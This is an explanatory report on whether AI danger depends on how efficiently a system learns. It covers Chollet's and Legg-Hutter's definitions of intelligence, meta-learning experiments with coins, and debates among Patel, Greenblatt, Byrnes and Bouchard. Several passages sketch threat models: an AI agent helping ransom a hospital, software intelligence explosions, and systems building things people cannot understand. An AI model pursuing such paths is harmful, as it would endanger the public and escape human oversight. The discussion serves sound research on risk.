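# Does AI risk depend on how efficiently a system learns, or only on what it can do?

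## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude get their abilities by training on far more text, computer code and other data than any person encounters in a lifetime. Once trained, they match or beat skilled people at many tasks. Some people who study the dangers of AI take the need for so much data as a sign that today's systems lack the part of intelligence that would make them dangerous on the largest scale. Others think it hardly matters how a system acquired an ability, since the harm comes from the ability.

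Suppose two companies each release an AI system. One learned from tens of trillions of words and the other from a few hundred million. That is roughly the gap between a leading model and a person by adulthood, according to estimates the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The two systems do equally well on every task anyone has tried. They write equally good software, find the same flaws in other people's software, and give a chemist the same help. Are they equally dangerous?

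For many harms, the answer seems to be yes. A thief who wants to know the flaw in a bank's software can get it from either system, and the bank is no safer if one of them needed most of the internet as training data. But the second company also owns a learning method that needs very little data, and it can use that method on other subjects, including those on which little data exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses board games to show the difference between a system and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the learning method that mastered chess can master Go as well. So if the second system were frozen on release, it might do as badly as the first in a situation that nobody foresaw, and the advantage would lie with its makers, who have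 the method.

### The vocabulary

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. For example, it learns to put a high probability on "minutes" after the words "simmer for twenty". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, puts the length of pretraining at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the result. The most important of these for this question is reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial, making behaviour that earns a reward more likely. A model might write the same program several hundred times, and training then strengthens whatever led to the versions that passed an automatic test.

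All of this works by adjusting the weights, the numbers in a neural network that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights usually stay fixed after release. Anyone who copies them onto a thousand machines has a thousand copies of the same skills without any more training. This is an example of amortisation, which means doing a large amount of learning once so that each later use is fast and takes little computation.

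In-context learning is a model's adaptation to information in its current input, without any change to its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave the model a few clumsy English sentences paired with corrected versions, and it then corrected new sentences in the same way. The adaptation lasts only as long as the input does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to amnesia in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

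Continual learning is lasting learning after release, through changed weights or stored memory. An assistant with this ability, corrected in March about how one firm files its invoices, would still get them right in June. Current systems manage a little of this by keeping notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude saves information from chats in a separate database and looks it up like an attached file, while its weights stay the same. How much notes can achieve is disputed. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays once, writes advice for the next and leaves. He argues that no advice will let the last student play well at the first attempt, however long the queue. This seems right for the saxophone but less obviously right for office work, where much of what a newcomer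 lacks is facts that would fit on a page.

The training distribution is the range of situations and tasks that the training data covers. A request for help with Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, falls well inside it for any current model. A request for help with a programming language that a firm invented last month falls outside it, although the boundary is blurry because a new language usually resembles an existing one.

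Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If two teenagers pass the same driving test, one after twenty hours of practice and the other after sixty, the first is more sample-efficient. The phrase may cover several abilities. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists driving, guessing the rule behind a puzzle from a couple of examples, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem, and asks whether these are the same skill. If they aren't, a system could be good at one and bad at another.

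Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, regardless of how much data it uses. A learner can easily have high sample efficiency but low compute efficiency. For example, a chess program might learn the rules from a hundred real games and then play forty million more against itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered nearly the same example in the discussion under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). The difference affects who could build a dangerous system, because a learner that needs little data but a lot of computation still requires a data centre, while one that needs little computation might require only a good gaming computer.

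Deployed capability is what a trained system can do in use, with its tools, its memory and the computation its operator provides. A model that misses a bug when it must answer at once may find it when it can run the program and work for an hour. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds web access, filters and other software. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later-stage training and from extra computation at the time of use. Deployed capability can therefore rise a good deal without a change in how efficiently the model first learned.

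A threat model describes a path from an AI system to serious harm, including the abilities and conditions each step needs. For example, an unskilled gang might ask an AI agent to find a way into a hospital's network, write the code to exploit it, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. One condition would be that the hospital had failed to update its software. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists threat modelling and capability evaluations among the practices that the international report highlights. The two are useful together because an evaluation measures what a system can do when it is tested, while a threat model may include a step where the system has to learn something that no test covered.

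### Three places where efficiency could matter

Efficient learning can be relevant to AI risk during a system's original training, when the system adapts to new circumstances after training, or when it helps build a successor. People who debate the question often have different stages in mind.

In original training, efficiency affects how much training a skill takes and whether a developer can instil it at all. An inefficient learner can still acquire a skill for which millions of examples exist, such as writing computer code, but it may not acquire one for which there are only a few. After training, efficiency affects whether a system already in use can adapt to an unfamiliar network, or to a defender who changes tactics halfway through an attack. When an AI system builds its successors, it acts as the researcher, and the learner is the system it produces. A system with poor sample efficiency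 might design one with good sample efficiency, but it might not if the design work itself requires quick learning.

A system can be inefficient in training but need few examples of a new task in use. GPT-3, now an old system, is an example. It trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Brown and colleagues listed "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" among its limitations, since it had seen far more text than a person does in a lifetime. In the same passage, they said it took a step towards human-like efficiency in use, where it often needed only one example or a description of a task. They were unsure whether the model was learning a new task on the spot or recognising one from its training. They guessed that it depends on the task, and that a model must learn translation in pretraining but probably learns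 to use a made-up word on the spot.

A newer example supports the same point. In an August 2026 debate with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a leading model can understand a large code base after an hour or less about as well as a person does after perhaps a few weeks. He said its understanding then levels off and doesn't catch up with that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement. If it is even roughly right, a model that learns very slowly over its whole training can still learn very quickly over an afternoon.

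It also means that what a system can do includes what it can learn to do. If it can master unfamiliar code in an hour, that is one of its deployed capabilities, and a good enough test would reveal it. People still disagree about how much new learning a harmful project requires, and whether a system that needed enormous amounts of data to train can do that learning.

### The main positions

One position is that what a system can do when deployed is enough to make it dangerous. Greenblatt argues that AI systems sufficiently good at research and development, including the design of chips, factories and robots, could transform the world even if they were bad at politics, and that people might then no longer understand what the systems were building. His argument doesn't require them to learn as efficiently as a person. But he expects them to become very good at picking up unfamiliar work through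 a scaled-up form of in-context learning, so his view depends more on adaptation after training than a brief summary suggests.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) holds that AI can be dangerous on the largest scale only if it learns new things quickly. He expects superintelligence to come from a more brain-like kind of AI, whose copies could enter a field like industrial design and "just figure it out", as people do. He does not think large language models will ever reach it. He considers the dangers of AI before brain-like AI arrives a lesser problem that plenty of others are working on.

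Another view is that inefficient systems are dangerous mainly because they may help to build efficient ones. In Forethought's account, data-hungry systems first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then produce a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The first part of this account is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without more hardware. Forethought's argument is about speed more than harm, but anyone who accepts it and also fears the fast learner that Byrnes describes has a reason to worry about the slow learners that come first.

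These views can overlap. Greenblatt, for example, also expects AI research to be self-reinforcing. Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the new kind of AI, but he expects them to be useful research tools, as ordinary software libraries already are. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the Forethought story for a different reason. A system that can learn from little data still needs some data, and Reed argues that for most tasks outside programming, such as negotiating with a militia, there is no record of people doing the task. He thinks the missing experience has to come from using AI in the world, which takes time and happens in the open.

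Some people find the gap in efficiency reassuring. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares Byrnes with Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both believe that current methods lack something fundamental. Bouchard concludes that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes worries about what will happen once it is found.

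### An open question in 2026

Patel's June essay shows how unsettled this is, because he thinks the gap is enormous but does not conclude that it makes AI harmless or useless. He starts with sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence (there are others, some formal) and doubts that AI companies have improved it much in recent years. He thinks models got better mainly because companies widened the training distribution. They paid experts in one speciality after another to produce examples. They also used reinforcement learning to generate data, using large amounts of computation to find answers that pass a check and then training the model on those answers.

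Near the end, Patel asks whether sample efficiency matters, and answers that for a large share of office work it may not. Many accountants and programmers do the same tasks, so companies can train models for them. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the largest store of shared code, before writing decent software would not be worth hiring, but a company can spread the cost of training a model this way over billions of sessions. Patel is writing about revenue, but the same reasoning applies to any crime made up of common tasks, and writing convincing fraudulent emails is surely one.

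It carries over less well to work that nobody can train for in advance. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve such work every day. As he describes it, the companies plan to handle these jobs by automating AI research first and leaving the automated researchers to improve sample efficiency. He ends the essay by asking whether systems without human-level sample efficiency can solve the research problems that stand between them and human-like learning, a question he promises to take up in a later post. By August he had debated it with Greenblatt. He wrote afterwards that he had long been sceptical of this kind of runaway progress, and that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that it was plausible.

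## Definitions of intelligence: skill or the speed of learning

Arguments about whether slow learners can be dangerous often turn into arguments about what intelligence is. Some definitions are based on what a system can do, and others on how efficiently it learns. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes the second approach. It defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. On this view, skill is only a product of intelligence. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with something new.

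Chollet offered this definition as a goal for researchers, not as the only correct one. He thought they needed a goal because they kept building systems that excelled at particular games while learning little from them about flexible intelligence.

### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the definition is

$$\text{Intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\, w \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

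The average covers the tasks in a chosen scope, such as everything an ordinary person can learn to do. The weight *w* is the level of skill a task requires multiplied by the value the evaluator places on reaching that level.

The other terms all refer to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Priors (*P*) are the share of that program that the system contains before training. Experience (*E*) is the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the program's length. Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) is the share of the program missing from the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, taken together.

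Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled numbers. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, although that program is longer. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples is not enough for new ones.

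Experience counts only the steps a system still learns from. If two systems go through the same hundred steps, a fast learner that absorbs the lesson in ten has ten steps of experience, while a slow learner that needs them all has a hundred.

In an invented example, two systems learn two tasks. Each task needs a program of 100 bits, and both systems start with 20 of them. On the unfamiliar task, training supplies another 40 bits, and the systems must work out the remaining 40. On the familiar task, training supplies 70 and leaves 10. One system is a slow learner and has to see each piece of information ten times. Both systems end up equally good at both tasks, and *w* is 1 throughout.

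| System and task | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, unfamiliar task | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Fast learner, familiar task | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Slow learner, unfamiliar task | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Slow learner, familiar task | 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The fast learner averages 0.39 and the slow one 0.05, so the first is about seven times as intelligent by this measure. Someone who met only the finished programs could not tell which was which. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.)

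Nobody can work out such numbers for a real system. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computer program can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task, or even get reliably close. The answer also depends on the programming language. Suppose the generalisation difficulty is 1 bit out of 100, or 0.01. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, it becomes 1,000,001 out of 1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that was rated trivial is now rated almost as hard as possible. Gurevich still likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and thinks the mathematics works better as inspiration than as a literal measure. That seems fair, and most of what Chollet says about AI doesn't depend on the formula.

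### Buying skill

Chollet's main complaint about tests of skill is that a developer can get a high score on any of them by writing knowledge of the task into the system or by adding training data. He gives the deliberately crude example of a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the system plays the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it can play any game for which the developer can generate unlimited data, but it will be useless at everything else.

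People have to learn their skills, so those skills are evidence of a broader ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other things. We can't infer from a chess program's skill that it can learn other things.

His best example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players in a version restricted to 16 characters instead of more than a hundred. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

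Both parts of that story matter for AI risk. The skill the system gained through training was enough to win its first matches against the best players alive, but it failed once many opponents could study it and try again. An attack that needs to succeed only once resembles those first matches. Holding on to a stolen network against a determined security team is more like the later ones, because the defenders can study the attacker and keep trying.

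Chollet separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of the system's abilities at one task. A released language model is hard to classify as one or the other. Its weights are fixed, as in a skill program. But in a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a grammar book and a dictionary in its input. That looks like acquiring a skill. If so, the model is itself a learning system, and everything it absorbed in pretraining is part of its priors. Scoring the training procedure would measure how efficiently a company makes models, while scoring the released model would measure how well it adapts in use. As with GPT-3, the two results could differ widely.

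The formula covers only efficiency with information. Chollet lists other kinds that one could add:

- computation, both to produce a skill and to use it
- time, where a skill is needed quickly
- energy
- risk, where gathering experience is dangerous for the learner

He expected these to matter in specialised settings, and crime is arguably one. A hacker who has to fail a thousand times on a live network will probably set off an alarm, and the owner may fix the flaw in the meantime. If the hacker can practise on a private copy of the same software, the thousand failures use up only computation.

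### Definitions that start from performance

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a different approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected some 70 informal definitions and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, which is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some weighting of this kind is necessary because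 there are infinitely many environments, and no average can treat them all equally.

Learning speed doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the score because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and collects rewards while it finds out. For example, one of two buttons might give half a point if pressed on the first turn, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, while the other gives nothing. An agent that presses the wrong button once and then switches for good collects half a point in total, while one that presses it four times before switching collects a sixteenth.

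*Universal Intelligence* places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so its measure does not penalize an agent for starting the test with a vast store of knowledge, whereas Chollet's definition would. In this report's terms, the measure rewards sample efficiency during the test and ignores compute efficiency. The top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run. According to *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023), AIXI picks the best possible action at every step, given perfect inference from what it has seen. Like Chollet's definition, the measure relies on a quantity that is impossible to compute, in this case *K*, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

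Chollet objects to the word "universal" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, much as a fit human body is good at running and climbing but could not survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that people can learn, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent.

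Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, defined intelligence in 2008 as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers. "Cross-domain" means doing so in many domains, which excludes a beaver that is good only at building dams. "Efficient" means using limited resources, such as time and computing power. This definition bears more directly on risk than Chollet's, because it concerns an agent's ability to achieve its preferred outcomes in the world and does not single out training data.

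In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI systems by how well they perform against skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can. A "competent" system reaches at least the median, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The grades don't depend on the process behind the performance, so the two companies' systems from the start of this report would get the same grade. However, the paper includes learning new skills among the abilities a general system needs, so learning after release still counts.

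### From "not intelligent" to "not dangerous"

Chollet accepts that, by his definition, a system can be excellent at its work and have almost no intelligence. *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, gives his view that large language models have "near-zero intelligence" despite their impressive abilities.

A system that doesn't count as intelligent under a definition based on learning speed may still be dangerous. If it can write working attack code, the code works whatever people call the system. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes how training on enormous amounts of data could make models surprisingly skilled at many tasks while their fluid intelligence stays weak. A contributor to *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* doubts that current AI can manage the full range of human thought, but considers that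 largely separate from whether it can destroy us, since someone could connect a deep learning system to a nuclear arsenal. That system would need very little ability, because people would have given it the power to do harm.

Chollet's own worries about AI don't require it to be intelligent in his sense. In *What worries me about AI*, he describes how companies with enough personal data could build psychological profiles that predict when someone will start a new relationship, or who is at risk of suicide. Matching one person's behaviour against that of thousands of similar people is a skill that a system can gain from large amounts of data.

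According to the description of the MLST episode, he doesn't share some researchers' apocalyptic concerns and regards intelligence as a tool for turning information into useful models, with the danger lying in how people use it. He also rejects the idea of a runaway intelligence explosion. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he argues that a single human brain clearly can't design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions that have lived has done so. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any of those billions tried, and the people who now build AI work in large organisations with computers and a century of earlier research. It might show that one isolated mind can't do it, but few forecasts of an intelligence explosion involve one.

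Chollet makes a testable claim that bears on danger. He distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers. Training can prepare a system for many situations of the first kind, but in the 2024 interview he said it can never cover everything, because the world changes every day. If he is right, a system that relies on skill gained from training should do much worse in situations nobody prepared it for than one would expect from its usual scores. He said he would change his mind if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to a truly novel task, and he built his ARC-AGI puzzles to look for such cases.

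An AI system's lack of fluid intelligence protects people from a particular threat only if some step of the threat involves a situation of the second kind. Defenders might even create such situations by changing their own systems often, as the Dota players did with their tactics. The protection would last until the developers trained the AI system on the new situation. Chollet notes that his two kinds of novelty become the same if one counts the developer as part of the system, and for some threats one probably should. For example, a criminal group that retrains its model every week can adapt even if the model can't.

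### The "frozen skills" argument

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard 2025) makes the most forceful case that skill without fast learning isn't enough for general intelligence. Its main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar studied human games and then played 60,000 years' worth against itself. For comparison, Bouchard assumes that a human professional has played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, which is very generous to AlphaStar. Even that adds up to only 23 years of practice, so the human learned more than 2,500 times faster.

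AlphaStar's win rate then levelled off within the top league. Some leading players guessed that this was because the league is small, so the same people played AlphaStar repeatedly and learned to beat it. Bouchard expects the machine to have the advantage in a best-of-five match and the human in a best-of-100 match spread over a month. Bouchard argues that when people say someone has a skill, they mean that the person can also adapt when the game changes, and that it's misleading to credit a system that no longer learns with the same skill. Bouchard thinks that letting the system keep learning after release wouldn't be enough, because it would still learn far too slowly.

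This is a persuasive account of what people mean by "skill", but it has done less well as a forecast. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. David Mathers, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that Claude had raised a clever objection to one of his philosophical ideas, and that he was fairly sure nobody had published it. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so the part of the argument about novel ideas has failed. The part about adapting to change still stands, because a new theorem can come from a field in which a model has had an enormous amount of practice.

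Mathers also pointed out that the same learning techniques had worked on images, language, computer code, proteins and the board game Go. The method may therefore be more general than any system it has produced. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Mathers thought this estimate was far too low, though he himself guessed that AGI was about 25 years away, and he said it was good that people were preparing.

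In February 2026 Bouchard argued that too little is known about how anyone will build AGI for current spending on AGI safety to be useful, and compared it to paying philosophers in the 1920s to think about social media addiction. Bouchard called work on present systems, such as stopping chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice, "modestly useful today". Aïda Lahlou, another participant, had argued that safety spending would be useful even if AGI never came, because it would improve cybersecurity and protection against biological threats.

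Bouchard's conclusion leaves out harms larger than bad medical advice but smaller than those of AGI, such as a large cyberattack by a system with frozen skills. Bouchard also assumes that the case for worrying about AGI depends on language models. A participant in the discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI* noted that many people argued for work on catastrophic AI risk before today's kind of AI existed. Byrnes's fear of a more brain-like successor doesn't depend on language models either.

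## How a slow learner can produce a system that adapts quickly

Training can put the ability to adapt into a system's weights, so the fixed collection of abilities in Bouchard's argument about frozen skills can include it. A network may need a million observations to acquire a method of learning and then, with its weights frozen, use that method to learn something new from only three. Experiments with small networks support this well, but people disagree about how far it extends, particularly whether a language model could learn a whole new subject from its input.

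### Paying for the learning in advance

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes two ways of solving problems in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works on each problem from scratch when it comes up. A direct chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then plays the best move it has found. An amortised system does most of its computation beforehand, by learning a mapping from problems to answers. It can then choose a move in a new chess position with one quick computation.

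The average cost of an answer from an amortised system is

$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{C_{\text{training}}}{N} + c_{\text{use}}$$

where *C* is the cost of training, *N* is the number of uses and *c* is the cost of running the system once. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a system that reads damaged shipping labels, and one cent to read each label after that. If the owner has only a thousand labels, each costs just over $10,000. With a billion labels, each costs two cents. If the alternative is to pay someone a dollar a label, the system becomes the cheaper choice after about 10.1 million labels.

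Anyone who steals the finished weights, or downloads them from a developer that gives them away, pays only the one cent. Inefficient training limits who can build such a system but does little to limit who can use it afterwards.

People amortise too. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) gives the example of a picture of a dalmatian that most viewers can't make out at first, but recognise instantly every time once they have seen the dog. In one experiment, 146 people answered questions about an army whose officers were being offered bribes. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Some people answered a simple question about one officer before a harder question that built on it, and their first answers partly predicted their second ones (a correlation of 0.28). There was no such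 link among people who got the questions in the opposite order. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster if the simpler one came first. These are modest effects in a small puzzle, but they suggest that people reuse earlier conclusions, presumably including wrong ones.

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, built algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. These quick answers tend to be worse than those a full calculation would give. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, call this shortfall the amortisation gap and try to close it by having the system improve its answer over several rounds.

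Amortisation also needs a lot of data. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while one that learns a mapping must see millions of games. Many systems combine search with a learned mapping. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a trained network suggests promising moves and a search examines them. Millidge thinks people work in a similar way, acting on autopilot when a task is familiar and planning when it is new and important enough. He regards the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out as a very basic kind of planning.

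Millidge also thinks that mainly amortised systems are likely to be much safer than powerful direct optimisers. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before. An amortised system should stay fairly close to its training data and is less likely to make a sudden leap from a small amount of new data. For instance, he expects a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 to produce something like present-day people's guesses at its contents.

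That is some reassurance about slow learners, but it depends on the kind of problem they are trained on. If a system is trained on learning problems, the mapping it acquires is a way of learning.

### How a network learns to learn about coins

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with coins that may be biased. For each training sequence, a computer picks a coin's probability of heads at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and simulates ten flips. Before each flip, the network gives a probability of heads. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up, which is about 0.11 if it gave that side 90% and about 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. Ortega and colleagues used 100,000 sequences, or a million flips, and a network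 with only 20 memory cells.

Nobody tells the network which coin it is watching, and the next sequence will come from a different one, so it gains nothing by memorising the right answer for any particular coin. It gets the lowest average penalty by weighing up all the possible coins according to how well they fit the flips so far. This is Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method of updating beliefs on evidence:

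$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{flips so far}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{flips so far}) \, P(\text{heads} \mid \theta)$$

Here θ is a possible bias. The sum takes the chance of heads for each bias and weights it by how probable that bias is after the flips so far. (For a continuous range of biases, an integral replaces the sum.) When every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the answer simplifies to

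$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\text{heads} + 1}{\text{flips} + 2}$$

Before any flips, this gives heads a probability of 1/2. After three heads in a row, it gives 4/5. The prediction moves so far because three heads nearly rule out a coin with a bias of 0.1, which would produce them only once in a thousand tries, while a coin with a bias of 0.9 would produce them about 73% of the time.

The network does this with its weights fixed. Only its memory changes as the flips come in, and it needs to hold only the number of heads and the number of tails. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the trained network's memory states, they found a grid very similar to that of a program written to keep those two counts.

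So a learner that needed a million flips in training produced a system that learns about a new coin almost as fast as is mathematically possible.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the idea on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks. In the other four, the player chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and had to balance trying both against sticking with the one that had paid better so far. After training, the networks' behaviour almost exactly matched the ideal. The researchers also tried to translate the networks' internal states into those of the ideal method, which worked well, and to translate in the other direction, which worked less well. They suspect that the networks keep details the ideal method discards, such as the order in which coin flips came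 up heads or tails.

Mikulik and colleagues warn that their result holds only if the network can represent the ideal strategy and training reaches it. These conditions may not hold on harder tasks.

Language models may do something similar on a huge scale. A document has hidden features, such as its language, its author's expertise and the conventions of any code it contains. A model that works these out from the first page will predict the second page better. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the general result as a model with fixed parameters that carries out an adaptive algorithm through its activations, the temporary values a network computes from its input. The Bayesian account is still a conjecture for large language models, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for all written text and compare a model with them, as Mikulik and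 colleagues did with their small networks.

GPT-3's developers left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. If the account is roughly right, that question is somewhat less puzzling. In the coin example the two are the same, because learning a coin's bias means recognising which of the coins covered by the training it resembles.

### When the coin lies outside the training range

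Suppose instead that every coin in training had a bias between 0.4 and 0.6. Three heads in a row are now weak evidence. A coin with a bias of 0.6 produces them about 22% of the time and a coin with a bias of 0.4 about 6% of the time, so neither is close to being ruled out. The ideal prediction after three heads is

$$\frac{\int_{0.4}^{0.6} \theta^4 \, d\theta}{\int_{0.4}^{0.6} \theta^3 \, d\theta} = \frac{0.013504}{0.026} \approx 0.52$$

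The same calculation for longer runs gives these predictions:

| Heads in a row | Training coins from 0 to 1 | Training coins from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The prediction in the last column can never exceed 0.6, however many heads come up, because it is an average over coins with biases of at most 0.6. If this network is tested on a two-headed coin, neither more flips nor more training on the original kinds of coins will correct the error. The training has to include coins with higher biases.

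These are the ideal figures, and a real network could stray from them, particularly on runs much longer than any in its training. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on such runs depends on how well the network generalises. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 20 steps and showed examples in which the networks still worked at 30.

The ideal calculation also does not indicate that the coin is unlike any from training. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), an agent of this type acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain it was. The paper changes the training so that agents respond differently when they lack knowledge, and reports that this worked in simple decision-making experiments. Such an agent would still not know the new coin's bias, but it could become more cautious or look for help.

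Developers can also widen the range a system is trained on. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* mentions a 2022 experiment in which researchers created up to about 17 million tasks from one collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels, to produce networks that learn from a few examples. Companies that pay experts for examples also widen the range, at much greater expense. An unfamiliar company's computer network, built mostly from well-known software, may then resemble a new coin with a bias inside the trained range, but a defence that works on a principle no one has written about would lie outside it.

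### Byrnes's linear-algebra argument

Byrnes accepts that a language model can pick up new facts from its input, but he thinks a truly new field of knowledge is far beyond what it can learn that way, no matter how much input it gets. In his view, that takes the kind of learning that turns a 15-year-old into a world expert by age 35, where each new idea builds on earlier ones.

Byrnes first considers imitation, using the example of a network that watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of training and then has its weights frozen. He expects the imitator to copy the play it has seen, but not to keep improving as the original would. To keep improving, it would have to use its temporary activations to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the other network's weights. He grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, because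 it could consider every possible program, including the one that trained the original, whereas real networks cover a far smaller range of programs.

Byrnes's best-known example in this debate is a language model trained on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Someone then puts several linear-algebra textbooks into the model's input and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail.

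The prediction is based partly on how language models compute. A model produces each token in a single pass through a stack of layers. Information moves only upwards within that pass, so a lower layer can't use what a higher layer has computed. The model can process many parts of its input in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence.

Linear algebra seems to need a long chain of such steps. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only scales up or down, so understanding eigenvectors requires knowing what matrices are and how to multiply by them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 60 layers and needs 15 of them to make sense of each new concept. It would run out of layers after four concepts that build on one another. An ordinary model avoids this problem because it learned the concepts in training, so its early layers can recognise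 the word "matrix" and leave the later layers free for the question.

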